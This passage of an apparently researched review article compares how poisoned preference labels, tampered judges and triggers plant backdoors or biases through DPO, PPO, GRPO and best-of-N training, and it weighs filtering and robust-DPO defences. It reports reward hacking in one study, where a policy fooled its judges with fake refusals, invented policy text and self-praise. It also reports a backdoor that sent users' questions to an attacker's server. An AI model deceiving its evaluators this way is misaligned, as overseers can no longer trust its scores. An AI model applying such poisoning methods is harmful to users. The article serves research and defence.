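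A likely reason is that a trigger lets the policy fit both the swapped and the honest labels, by behaving differently when the trigger is present. Without a trigger, the swapped labels contradict the honest labels on similar prompts, and the policy follows the honest ones because there are more of them. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that developers should guard the prompts as well as the labels, since an attacker who can't add a trigger needs much more poison.

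Lower beta made the backdoor stronger in tests on Llama 2 with 4% and 5% poison. This fits the DPO derivation, in which the same difference in reward moves a low-beta policy further from its reference model.

### The effect of one swapped label

A theoretical result from May 2026 makes it possible to say exactly what a swapped label does, at least in a simple case. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* analyses log-linear policies, in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from a term that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training adjusts only the weights in the sum. Let $\Delta\psi$ be the difference between the features of the chosen answer and those of the rejected answer. An honest pair then contributes $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Delta\psi$ to the gradient, and the same pair with its labels swapped contributes $+\beta\,\sigma(m)\,\Delta\psi$.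 Because $\sigma(m)$ and $\sigma(-m)$ always add up to one, the swap changes the gradient by

$$\beta\,\sigma(m)\,\Delta\psi + \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Delta\psi = \beta\,\Delta\psi$$

The margin has dropped out. A swap has the same effect on the gradient at every point in training, whatever the policy currently prefers.

This complicates the explanation by weights. Swapping the labels of a high-margin pair adds a poisoned pair with a large weight but removes an honest pair with a very small one. For a low-margin pair, the added weight is smaller and the removed weight is larger, and the two sum to one in both cases. In a log-linear policy, then, weight alone can't explain the influence of high-margin pairs, which comes from their features. A large margin requires a large feature difference along the direction in which clean training moved the policy, so swapping such a pair pushes hard against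 what the policy would otherwise learn.

*DPOison-VL* (2026), which applies selected poisoning to models that handle both images and text, uses a criterion closer to this second account. It ranks candidate pairs by how much a DPO update on each would reduce the model's preference margin. That reduction depends on the direction of the pair's gradient as well as its size.

The theory also helps explain why poisoning with a trigger takes fewer tampered pairs. To force the policy to a chosen target, the shifts from all the swapped pairs must add up to a particular total. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves that no attack within a given number of swaps can succeed if the individual shifts are too small and point in too many different directions. A trigger that appears in every tampered prompt would plausibly give the shifts a common direction.

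The theory seems to contradict the experiments on beta. In the theory, each swap shifts the gradient in proportion to beta, so an attacker may need more swaps when beta is lower, assuming the total shift required stays the same. Pathmanathan and colleagues instead fixed the number of swaps and measured how harmful the trained policy became. They also used RMSprop, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient and so largely cancels an overall factor of beta. A policy with a low beta still has to move farther.

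The exact result does not extend to the models in the 2025 experiments. In a neural network, the shift caused by swapping a label depends on the current parameters, and adding a trigger changes the features as well as the label. The accompanying tests were small. In one, the researchers built a target from seven swaps among 50 pairs, and their methods recovered all seven. The same rule holds for a linear reward model and a log-linear policy, so the theorem alone is no reason to think DPO is more exposed than PPO.

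### Filtering out the poison

If so few pairs can do damage, a developer might hope to find and remove them. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested three kinds of filter, all developed for image classifiers, on models trained with 5% poisoned data.

The first flags examples whose internal representations stand out along the direction in which the data vary most. Poisoned examples tend to separate from the rest along this direction in image classifiers, but they did not in the language model. The second groups examples by their gradients. The only groups made up mostly of poison contained one to five pairs, so removing them would have changed little.

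The third filter removes pairs according to their loss. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison, however the researchers had chosen it. Removing pairs with unusually low loss caught about 60% of the selected poison but worked poorly on random poison. Low loss makes sense as a sign of poison if the policy had already learned the backdoor, because it would then fit the tampered labels closely. Even so, catching 60% of the poison in a 5% attack leaves about 850 tampered pairs, four times as many as in the 0.5% test.

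These failures support the paper's claim that the poison can evade existing filters, but only for these three kinds. None of them exploits a weakness of selected poison, which by construction consists of the pairs whose labels most strongly contradict a cleanly trained model's scores. A developer with a trusted reward model could look for strong disagreements between the labels and its scores. Honest labelling mistakes would cause false alarms, and random poison would be harder to spot.

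### Versions of DPO that resist swapped labels

Another response is to change DPO so that tampered pairs matter less, and researchers published two methods for this in October 2026. The first, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), uses the same three researchers' theorem about swapped labels for defense. The size of the shift, $\beta$ times the length of $\Delta\psi$, is the same whether or not someone has swapped the pair, so a developer can calculate before training how much harm each pair could do without knowing which pairs are tampered. The method, trimming, removes the highest-impact pairs, as many as the developer thinks an attacker might have tampered with. A variant adds a penalty that holds the policy closer to the reference model.

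They trained log-linear policies on 160,000 comparisons of Reddit posts and swapped 30% of the labels, a rate they describe as a severe stress test. The table shows the KL divergence between each policy and one that ordinary DPO learned from clean data, so lower is better. The two older methods included for comparison are rDPO, which corrects the loss for an assumed rate of random mistakes, and Dr.DPO, which gives less weight to pairs with high loss.

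| Method | Random swaps | Swaps on the highest-impact pairs | Swaps chosen to reach a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr.DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

No defence worked best against every attack. Trimming did very well against swaps on the highest-impact pairs, but the attacker and the defender used the same ranking in that test, so trimming removed every tampered pair. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the tampered pairs, along with many untampered ones, and did worse than no defence. The two older methods made the results much worse under both deliberate attacks.

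The results at lower rates matter more for backdoors. On a sample from Anthropic's wider preference dataset, Yang and colleagues found that a targeted attack on 5% of the pairs moved ordinary DPO by only 0.015, on a different KL scale. Trimming alone left this unchanged, but trimming with the penalty raised it to 0.039, so the defence distorted the policy more than the attack did. In a small neural policy, the penalty also helped at 30% and hurt at 5%.

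The second new method limits how strongly the policy can prefer one answer over another. In ordinary DPO, widening a pair's margin always lowers the loss a little. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, add a cost for large positive margins, so the best margin is finite, at about 2.9 if the developer allows for 5% wrong labels. They tested it on Llama 3.2 1B with 10% to 40% of the labels swapped, choosing pairs either at random or by the size of their margin under a reward model. Every method lost accuracy as more labels were swapped. rDPO did best against random swaps. Against swaps chosen by margin, Dr.DPO did well at the lower rates and TPO did best at the higher ones.

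Neither set of tests included a trigger, so they provide limited evidence about backdoors. Jian and Yang measured accuracy on clean test preferences, which can stay high in a model with a working backdoor, as it did in Rando and Tramèr's corrupted reward models. A trigger could also make Dr.DPO's weighting help the attacker. The 2025 filter tests suggest that tampered pairs have low loss once the policy has learned the trigger, and Dr.DPO would then give them more weight than difficult untampered pairs.

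Trimming looks more promising against selected backdoors, though it is also untested against them. At a poison rate of 0.5%, a developer would have to discard only a few hundred pairs, so little honest data would be lost. In a log-linear policy, high-margin pairs also tend to have large feature differences, so trimming should catch some of them. It would offer little protection against random poisoning, in which most tampered pairs have no unusual impact.

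## The view that the two routes are about equally exposed

The shares of tampered pairs often quoted for the two routes, 0.5% for DPO and 4% for PPO, come from attacks that chose their pairs differently. Pathmanathan and colleagues reached 0.5% with selected pairs, while Rando and Tramèr's 4% is for pairs picked at random. When both attackers pick at random, most of the gap disappears in the model family that both groups tested. There are also theoretical reasons to expect similar exposure, and one theorem even favours DPO.

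In the experiments below, researchers swapped the labels themselves and no AI judge took part. Poison rates are shares of the preference pairs.

### Two figures from two experiments

The PPO threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests. Rando and Tramèr put it at around 5%, while Pathmanathan and colleagues give at least 4% in their abstract, 3–4% in their introduction and 4–5% in their discussion.

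The two figures also differ in what they measure and how long the models were trained. The PPO figure uses clean-reward scores after one pass of training, while the DPO figure relies mainly on GPT-4's harm ratings after five passes. Neither group ran PPO on selected pairs at 0.5%, so there is no PPO figure that matches DPO's.

### Random poison on both routes

Pathmanathan and colleagues compared DPO and PPO directly in an appendix. They tampered with a random 10% of the pairs and set beta to 0.1. For PPO, they trained the reward model for one epoch and the policy for another. They trained DPO for two epochs because it learns a reward implicitly while it trains the policy. A clean reward model scored the answers from both methods about the same.

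*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment? Maybe More So Than You Think* concludes that under random poisoning DPO "didn't show an additional vulnerability compared to PPO", with both methods giving way when around 4% to 5% of the data is poisoned. This finding gets less attention than the 0.5% figure in the abstract, but it is the only part of the paper that compares the algorithms on equal terms.

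The appendix experiment is weak evidence on its own. Its 10% rate is about twice the threshold for PPO, and both backdoors may already have been close to full strength, so the two methods could still differ at 2%.

Their DPO results at lower rates are more useful. The table shows the score gap after two epochs of DPO on randomly poisoned data, the same training length as in the appendix. A gap near zero means no backdoor.

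| Poison rate (random pairs) | Llama 2 | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −0.20 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 1% | −0.04 | 0.08 | −0.40 |
| 4% | 0.41 | 1.63 | 4.72 |
| 5% | 2.12 | 1.57 | 5.90 |

Llama 2 is the best model for comparison because Rando and Tramèr also used it. With DPO, its backdoor is faint at 4% poison and clear at 5%, the level at which the backdoor appeared under PPO. Longer training also has a similar effect on both routes. The DPO gap at 4% grew from 0.41 after two epochs to 1.67 after three and 3.09 after four, and a second pass of PPO made 3% poison sufficient.

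The results for Gemma and Mistral complicate the comparison. Gemma already had a strong backdoor at 4%, and since no one tested it between 1% and 4%, its DPO threshold could be well below PPO's. Neither group reports PPO thresholds for Gemma or Mistral. The differences between models under DPO are larger than any difference between DPO and PPO in Llama 2, so a comparison that changed both the model and the method would show very little about the method.

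The evidence for equal exposure under random poisoning therefore comes mostly from one model family and one dataset. Sanderson and colleagues later found a wide gap between the two routes under random poisoning, in models whose supervised training included thousands of refusals.

Random poisoning is still the better guide to a tampered judge, which has no ranking of the pairs to select from.

### Selected poison through PPO

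All this is compatible with the view of Pathmanathan and colleagues that PPO is safer because selecting pairs helps an attacker against DPO but not against PPO. They suspect that learning in two stages makes PPO robust to efficient attacks, though it gives no extra protection against random ones.

The evidence that selection fails against PPO is limited. Pathmanathan and colleagues cite Rando and Tramèr's work as showing that selection brought no gain. Rando and Tramèr tested selection at six poison rates, but almost entirely on reward models. They put selected pairs through PPO only at a 3% rate, with a 7B policy and one pass. If selection had cut the poison needed by a factor of four, as it roughly did in DPO, the threshold would have fallen to little more than 1%, and 3% should have been more than enough. The run is therefore evidence against a gain of that size, but it can't rule out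 a smaller one, and it is a single run of a training method that Rando and Tramèr call brittle.

Their rule of selecting the pairs with the widest gap in clean-reward scores may also have suited PPO badly. It is a reasonable way to find pairs that matter to a reward model, but PPO's policy learns from its own answers, and different pairs could affect it most. Pathmanathan and colleagues leave finding PPO's most influential pairs to future work.

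Choosing which preference pairs to poison can help an attack on PPO when the attacker wants a different behaviour. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model write longer answers, which would raise costs for customers who pay by length. They swapped the labels on 5% of 330,000 harmlessness preference pairs, then trained a reward model and ran PPO on a 7B LLaMA model.

Their method favours pairs in which the rejected answer is much longer than the chosen one. It also leaves out pairs whose two answers get very different scores from a clean reward model, so that swapping the labels does little damage to safety training. This is nearly the reverse of Rando and Tramèr's rule, which was to pick the pairs with the widest differences in score. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also swapped labels on randomly chosen pairs with a longer rejected answer.

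| Training data | Average answer length (tokens) | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 | – | 7.4% |
| 5% random swaps | 73.5 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| 5% selected swaps | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |

Selected swaps added about 22 tokens to the average answer, compared with 10 for random swaps, and did less damage to safety. Wang and colleagues also planted a backdoor by tampering only with questions that begin with "How". The backdoored model gave longer answers than the clean model to 70% of test questions with that word and 54% of those without it. Selected swaps again worked much better than random ones.

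These results refute the general claim that selection is useless against PPO. They don't show how much selection reduces the amount of poison needed, because the main comparison used only one poison rate. Length is also an easy target, because a policy's answers vary in length from the start, so PPO always has some longer ones to reward. We still don't know whether selection would help plant harmful answers through PPO.

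The "How" trigger is closer to a judge's situation than SUDO is, because it occurs naturally in the prompts and the attacker only has to change labels.

### One estimation problem behind both methods

A theoretical argument for equal exposure starts from the fact that a reward model and DPO fit the same kind of data with almost the same loss. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) shows that, for linear rewards and log-linear policies, learning from preferences reduces in both cases to logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features.

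With $\Delta\psi$ for the difference between the two answers' features, the predicted probability that the first answer wins is

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(w\cdot\Delta\psi)$$

For a reward model, $w$ holds the weights that turn an answer's features into its score. For DPO, $w$ equals $\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$, where $\theta$ and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ are the weights of the policy and the reference model. If the features are the same, an attacker who swaps labels distorts the same estimate in both cases.

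Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who can inspect the whole dataset and then set the labels on a fixed share of the pairs. They bound how much true reward the final policy can lose as a result. For a learner that always gives the answer its reward model scores highest, the loss is at most twice the error in the estimated weights.

This supports the view that the two routes are similarly exposed up to the point where the estimate becomes a policy. It doesn't cover PPO in practice, because the reward-based learner in the analysis computes its best policy exactly. The bound also applies only to the average reward over all prompts. A backdoor triggered by a rare phrase could do great harm on prompts containing that phrase while barely changing the average, so a good bound doesn't rule one out.

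Equally accurate estimates don't ensure equally good policies either. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives one small example in which reward-based training earns more true reward than DPO, and another in which DPO earns more. Both examples use log-linear policies, and neither involves an attacker. Which method does better depends on the rewards and on which policies the learner can represent.

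### A theorem that favours DPO

Nika and colleagues study an attacker who adds preference pairs to a set of $\bar n$ honest ones instead of swapping labels. The attacker knows everything about the learner and can find two answers whose features differ in any desired way. Nika and colleagues compare the two routes by the smallest number of added pairs that brings the trained policy within a small distance of the target. This number is $n_{\text{DPO}}$ for DPO and $n_{\text{RM}}$ for training through a reward model.

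Both learners have an additional penalty of strength $\lambda$, which pulls the reward model's weights towards zero and DPO's policy weights towards those of the reference model. The attacker's pairs have to overcome this pull.

One pair can contribute only a limited amount. Let $m$ be the trained model's margin in favor of the attacker's chosen answer. A pair with a large difference in features pulls harder, but it also produces a large margin, and the loss discounts pairs the model already fits well. The product of the two effects is $m/(1+e^{m})$, which never exceeds about 0.278, a value Nika and colleagues call $\xi_{\max}$. With no honest data, the number of pairs needed therefore grows with the square of the distance the weights have to move.

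Their Theorem 6.1 states that $n_{\text{DPO}} \ge \kappa\, n_{\text{RM}}$. For single prompts and answers,

$$\kappa = \frac{\dfrac{\lambda}{\xi_{\max}}\big(\lVert\theta^{\dagger}-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert-\delta\big)^2-\bar n}{\left\lceil\dfrac{1}{\xi_{\max}}\big(\lambda\lVert w^{\dagger}\rVert^2+2\bar n\lVert w^{\dagger}\rVert\big)\right\rceil}$$

Here $\theta^{\dagger}$ stands for the target policy's weights, $w^{\dagger}$ for the weights of a reward that makes the target optimal, and $\delta$ for the permitted error in the policy's weights. The brackets in the denominator round up to a whole number. The numerator is a lower bound on the number of pairs an attacker needs against DPO, and the denominator is a number of pairs that is enough against the reward-based learner. If $\kappa$ is 10, an attacker on DPO needs at least ten times as many pairs as would be enough against the reward-based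 learner.

Nika and colleagues' conclusion about distant targets rests on $\kappa$, which grows as the target moves away from the reference model.

A small example shows the sizes involved. Let beta be 0.1, let $\lambda$ and $\delta$ both be 1, and let the reward model and the policy use the same features. A reward that makes the target optimal is then beta times the change in the policy's weights, so $w^{\dagger}=0.1\,(\theta^{\dagger}-\theta_{\text{ref}})$. With no honest data, the bounds behind the theorem give these numbers:

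| Distance from reference model to target | Pairs that suffice against reward-based training | Pairs needed at minimum against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 292 |
| 20 | 15 | 1,298 |

For scale, a policy at distance 2 can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most about 55.

DPO's large apparent advantage comes almost entirely from the penalty. Because beta is 0.1, the reward weights have to move only a tenth as far as the policy weights. The penalty grows with the square of the distance, so with the same $\lambda$, the penalty for learning the backdoor is a hundred times larger in DPO. If DPO's $\lambda$ were a hundredth as large, the two learners would be solving the same logistic regression, and the attacker would need the same number of pairs against each. The DPO loss of Rafailov and colleagues has no such penalty. The theorem is therefore better evidence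 that regularisation protects a learner than that DPO does.

Honest data also change the result. With 1,000 honest pairs and the other values unchanged, $\kappa$ is only 0.02 at distance 20, so the attacker on DPO needs at least 2% as many pairs. Because $\kappa$ is only a lower bound, this leaves open which route is more exposed. In this example $\kappa$ passes 1 only at a distance of about 206, where the odds between two answers can change by a factor with about 180 digits. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is meaningful only for distant targets or small honest datasets, but they argue that attackers' targets are usually far from the reference model.

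The example assumes $\delta = 1$. The theorem requires the error allowance to exceed a threshold that depends on a constant, which Nika and colleagues prove exists but do not calculate. A larger allowance would lower $\kappa$.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem's reward-based learner doesn't have to sample answers, so the analysis leaves out the difficulty of finding rare ones. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer with a probability of one in a million, and a corrupted reward model scores it two points above every alternative. With beta at 0.1, the optimal policy gives that answer more than 99% of the time, but a real PPO run might never sample it. If the policy generated one answer to each of 42,500 triggered prompts, and its probabilities stayed at their starting values, the chance of producing the harmful answer at least once would be about 4%.

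An attack through PPO is therefore harder than the theorem implies, and the gap is largest for the distant targets where DPO appears to have the advantage.

The analysis also leaves out triggers. Nika and colleagues measure the distance between two policies as an average over prompts, weighted by how common each prompt is. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a thousand, adding a perfect backdoor changes a policy by at most 0.002 on a scale whose maximum is 2. Unless the permitted error is smaller than that, an attack could count as successful even if the resulting policy had no backdoor. A theorem about backdoors would have to measure success only on prompts that contain the trigger.

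The attacker also has more freedom than a tampered judge, which usually labels pairs that other models wrote. Nika and colleagues leave label swapping to future work. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studies it for log-linear DPO and describes it as the harder problem to analyse, partly because the attacker can only use comparisons already in the dataset. An attacker who can only swap labels may be unable to reach a target that could be reached with a few well-designed pairs. The theorem doesn't show whether that restriction would hinder an attacker more on one route than on the other.

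## The view that online training strengthens whatever a corrupted judge rewards

A third view is that online training is the more dangerous route. DPO uses the same tampered pairs throughout training, whereas in online training a corrupted judge or reward model scores everything the policy writes. Each time it rewards an answer, the policy becomes more likely to write similar ones, so a small bias could grow until it dominates.

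### How repeated scoring builds up a preference

Suppose the policy praises Larkfield in a share $p$ of its answers to prompts with "by next Tuesday", and the tampered judge scores those answers $g$ points higher than the rest. The policy's average reward rises by $g$ for each unit of $p$, and $p$ itself changes with its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, at the rate $p(1-p)$. The average push on the log-odds is therefore proportional to

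$$g\,p(1-p)$$

Online training reinforces praise weakly when few answers contain it, most strongly when half do, and weakly again when nearly all do. The effect is about nine times as strong when 10% of answers contain praise as when 1% do, because the judge has more praise to reward.

DPO has no such loop, and each pair loses weight as the policy comes to fit it. But developers often train on the same pairs several times, as Pathmanathan and colleagues did, so the policy can learn from each preference more than once.

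GRPO can make the loop stronger. The version that Liu and colleagues used subtracts the average score of an answer's group from the answer's own score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight answers to a prompt praises Larkfield and scores 5.1 while the other seven score 5.0, the praising answer gets a weight of about 2.6 in the update and the others get about −0.4. The weights would be the same if the judge had given the praising answer a 9. A corrupted judge can therefore have a large effect with a tiny bias, provided that the bias is consistent and little else makes the scores differ. In practice, other differences between answers also move the scores and dilute a small bias.

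### Three rounds of best-of-32

The main evidence for amplification comes from *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024). It considers an attacker, perhaps a marketing team, who wants a model to mention a chosen name favorably or unfavorably. The attacker adds new preference pairs to a public dataset but can't control how developers use it. The study did not involve an AI judge. The attack also has no trigger, so if it succeeds, the policy is biased but not backdoored.

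The researchers tried six names, each with a positive and a negative slant, on two datasets. They added 2,000 pairs (4.6%) to the 44,000 in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data (HH-RLHF), and 3,500 (1%) to the 349,000 in Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which is based on Reddit votes. Google's PaLM 2 wrote each planted answer by adding a mention of the name to an answer that people had preferred.

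They first trained an 11-billion-parameter policy to imitate the chosen answers, including planted ones, and trained a smaller reward model on the pairs. They then ran three rounds of best-of-N training, in which the policy generated 32 answers to each prompt and was trained to imitate the one the reward model scored highest. On HH-RLHF, the reward model scored about 1.4 million new answers in each round, although the attacker had added only 2,000 pairs.

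The reward models were easy to corrupt. On HH-RLHF, they preferred a positive planted answer to the original chosen answer 95% of the time, compared with 31% for an untampered reward model. For negative planted answers, the figures were 80% and 14%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 72%, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the tampering. When the researchers replaced each name with a related one, such as Coca-Cola with Pepsi, the reward models still preferred the positive answers 76% of the time.

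The table shows how often the policy's answers mentioned the name, whatever the slant.

| Name and intended slant | Dataset | After supervised training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola, positive | HH-RLHF | 8.1% | 57.3% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Refugees, positive | HH-RLHF | 3.5% | 21.0% | 79.5% | 99.7% |
| Pfizer, negative | HH-RLHF | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Shell, positive | SHP | 32.5% | 86.4% | 93.3% | 95.2% |
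| Coca-Cola, positive | SHP | 3.9% | 4.8% | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| Shell, negative | SHP | 6.5% | 8.0% | 5.1% | 3.8% |

In the first row, the mention goes from occasional to universal in three rounds, with no further action by the attacker. All six positive attacks on HH-RLHF ended above 99%. Across both datasets, 18 of the 24 attacks met the researchers' standard for success, which required the share of answers with the intended slant to trend upward and reach at least 10%.

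The failures show that online training doesn't strengthen everything a corrupted reward model prefers. Negative mentions of Pfizer stayed near 1% on HH-RLHF, where the reward model had learned the preference less well and chose the planted answer 77% of the time. Shell is harder to explain, because the reward model on SHP preferred the planted negative answers 92% of the time, yet negative mentions of Shell became rarer during training.

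Baumgärtner and colleagues looked for thresholds that predicted whether an attack would succeed. With one exception, the reward model in every successful attack preferred the planted answers at least 83% of the time. Every attack succeeded when the policy already made the intended kind of mention in more than 5.3% of its answers after supervised training. But the researchers drew these thresholds from 24 cases after seeing the results, and the thresholds don't explain why positive mentions of refugees on HH-RLHF and of Coca-Cola on SHP ended at such different frequencies, one near 100% and the other below 8%. Both started at almost the same frequency, with reward models that preferred the planted answers about equally often. This may be because the researchers tested their reward models on answers by PaLM 2, while training depended on how those models ranked the policy's own answers.

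The percentages may also overstate how often a user would see a mention. They count mentions in the top-ranked answer to each prompt, so they partly reflect how the reward model ranks answers.

Best-of-N probably helps the attacker more than PPO does. It trains the policy to imitate only the winning answer, with no KL penalty to limit how much the policy changes, and a behaviour found in 8% of samples will usually appear at least once among 32. PPO makes smaller adjustments, up or down, to the probability of every answer it samples. Baumgärtner and colleagues expect PPO to be vulnerable too, but they tested only best-of-N. They also didn't run DPO on the same pairs, so their results can't show that online training amplifies a bias more than DPO does.

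Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend training the policy and the reward model on data from separate sources. To approximate this, they took answers from policies that had gone through the fully poisoned process and had a clean reward model rank them again. After supervised training and after the first round, the clean model picked few answers that mentioned the planted name, even though the policy was producing them. Once most of the answers contained the name, the clean model picked them too, because there were few others. This test understates the value of a clean reward model, because the corrupted one had already amplified the mentions. A full test would retrain policies with the clean model in all three rounds, which they did not do.

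### Two early attacks with a trigger

Two experiments from 2023 passed a trigger through PPO. In the first, *BadGPT* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the attacker was a malicious supplier who controlled the whole training process and corrupted the reward model by poisoning 10% of its training data. The policy was GPT-2, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the trigger was the word "cf".

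| | Accuracy without the trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted reward model | 92.5% | 97.2% |
| Policy trained with it | 92.6% | 98.4% |

The trigger was as effective after PPO as before it. But Shi and colleagues' policy had only two plausible answers to choose from, so it would have produced the wrong one often enough for the reward model to reinforce it. It is much harder to plant a long harmful answer that the policy almost never writes, as Rando and Tramèr tried to do. *BadGPT* also gives no attack success rate for an untampered policy, which would sometimes misclassify a review anyway.

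In the second experiment, an attack by Wang and colleagues made a 7B policy write longer answers to questions beginning with "How". They swapped labels and didn't use an AI judge. The results for the reward model and the policy are directly comparable because both involve length.

| Labels used in training | Reward model prefers the longer answer: "How" questions | Reward model: other questions | Policy's average answer: "How" questions | Policy: other questions |
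|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 32.9% | 43.6% | 65.3 tokens | 62.3 tokens |
| Random swaps | 58.6% | 44.0% | 67.1 tokens | 61.3 tokens |
| Selected swaps | 64.8% | 44.3% | 80.8 tokens | 71.1 tokens |

With random swaps, the reward model's preferences changed sharply on "How" questions, but the policy's answers grew by only two tokens, so PPO filtered out most of the effect. With selected swaps, the reward model's preferences changed only slightly more, yet the policy's answers grew by more than 15 tokens. Its answers to other questions also grew by about nine tokens, although the reward model's preferences there had barely changed. PPO therefore strengthened the behaviour but made it less specific to the trigger. It probably spread because the policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on some prompts also changes its answers to others.

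Wang and colleagues found that longer PPO training made the policy more vulnerable, as the amplification view predicts. They also swapped labels to favour answers with exclamation marks, using no trigger, and the share of answers containing one rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.

### Policies that find a judge's weak points

In these attacks, the attacker decided in advance what the reward model should favour. Liu and colleagues used judges that nobody had tampered with and found that a policy can discover a judge's weaknesses by itself.

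The gold standard was a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, and smaller judges were trained to imitate its scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Policies were then trained with GRPO to maximize the smaller judges' scores, and gpt-oss-120b scored the results.

Policies trained against judges that gave immediate scores eventually got nearly full marks from those judges, but the policies' gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell. This pattern, in which a policy raises its score from the judge without getting better, is known as reward hacking. Larger judges delayed the decline, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

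The reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem, because the gold-standard scores kept rising too. Progress was slow for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then suddenly sped up. When the researchers read the answers of one model trained this way, based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it had learned to write answers that fooled both judges. When asked for an essay on good habits, it refused, citing a policy that forbade essays. It then wrote a line marking the end of its response, added an assessment praising the refusal, and made up the text of the policy. All 100 answers the researchers inspected used this strategy. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions to warn against the trick, but it still worked.

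The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that used GPT-4.1 to compare answers, the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time. Policies based on two other models did worse on the benchmark.

This is strong evidence that online training amplifies what a judge rewards, whatever its developer intended. It is weaker evidence about backdoors, because the deceptive text appeared in the policy's answers and no feature of the prompt triggered it. It also does not show that a policy would find a secret word planted in a judge. A policy can learn to write a persuasive refusal gradually, because each improvement earns a little more reward, but an arbitrary word earns nothing until the policy happens to write it.

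The experiment also shows that a standard check of a judge, its agreement with the gold standard, can fail to predict what a model will learn from training with that judge. The largest judge that gave immediate scores had slightly higher agreement (0.88, where 1 is perfect) than the smallest of the main reasoning judges (0.86). Yet training with the first led to falling gold-standard scores, while training with the second produced the deceptive policy.

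A milder case, with no attacker, reached the public. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins and other creatures unusually often. OpenAI found a reward signal that favoured such words and removed it. Mentions fell after it retired ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, the setting most closely associated with the habit, in March 2026. But GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had that personality.

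### Whether GRPO is safe by construction

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their poisoning experiments because they considered it "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction". They meant GRPO with rule-based rewards. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) likewise says that attacks on reward models don't apply to GRPO, because its rewards are verifiable.

GRPO does not require such rewards. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines it as a variant of PPO that drops the critic, which estimates expected reward. This definition leaves the source of the reward open. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), GRPO trains policies against a Bradley–Terry reward model learned from preference pairs, so tampered labels could affect the policy, just as a tampered judge could in Liu and colleagues' set-up.

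Even when a fixed rule supplies the reward, an attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, did this to models trained with verifiable rewards by poisoning less than 2% of the training set, without changing the program that checks the answers. Their poisoned examples made harmful answers earn more reward than refusals when the trigger was present. The trigger lowered the models' safety performance by an average of 73%, while performance on ordinary tasks was unaffected. A checking rule can also be faulty without any attack. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* reports that models asked to work out a general rule learned to list the answer for each example instead, because the checker accepted both.

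The attacker may not need access to the reinforcement learning stage. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026), the attacker poisons only the earlier supervised data. The planted behaviour is to send the user's question to a server the attacker runs and use the reply. After supervised training, the models did this in at most 0.2% of cases. The researchers then ran GRPO on clean data with uncorrupted rewards for correct answers. Because the server returned correct answers, using it earned more reward than answering without it.

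With Qwen3-8B, the rate stayed at zero for 144 steps and then climbed to nearly 100% by step 300. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it reached about 98%. On questions unlike those used in training, the rate was about 20% for Qwen3-8B and about 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

A version with a trigger also worked. The trigger was an ordinary instruction about how to answer multiple-choice questions, which appeared naturally in the clean training prompts. On held-out questions containing it, Qwen's rate rose from about 1% to 30%, and it stayed at zero on questions without it. Haiku's rate reached about 73% with the trigger and 7% without. Reinforcement learning mostly preserved the trigger in these runs, whereas Wang and colleagues' policy had partly lost it.

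Lai and colleagues also found that the same training failed to amplify the behaviour when they started from a model with a weaker backdoor, planted with a 2% poison rate in the supervised data. They argue that the behaviour must also earn more reward than the alternatives, and that training would suppress a behaviour that lowers reward. This fits Sanderson and colleagues' result with harmful answers, where PPO against an untampered reward model reduced a backdoor from supervised training to almost nothing.

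A corrupted judge could change that result by rewarding the harmful behaviour whenever the trigger appears. Lai and colleagues didn't test this, since they used uncorrupted rewards, but the mechanism they describe doesn't depend on why a behaviour gets more reward.

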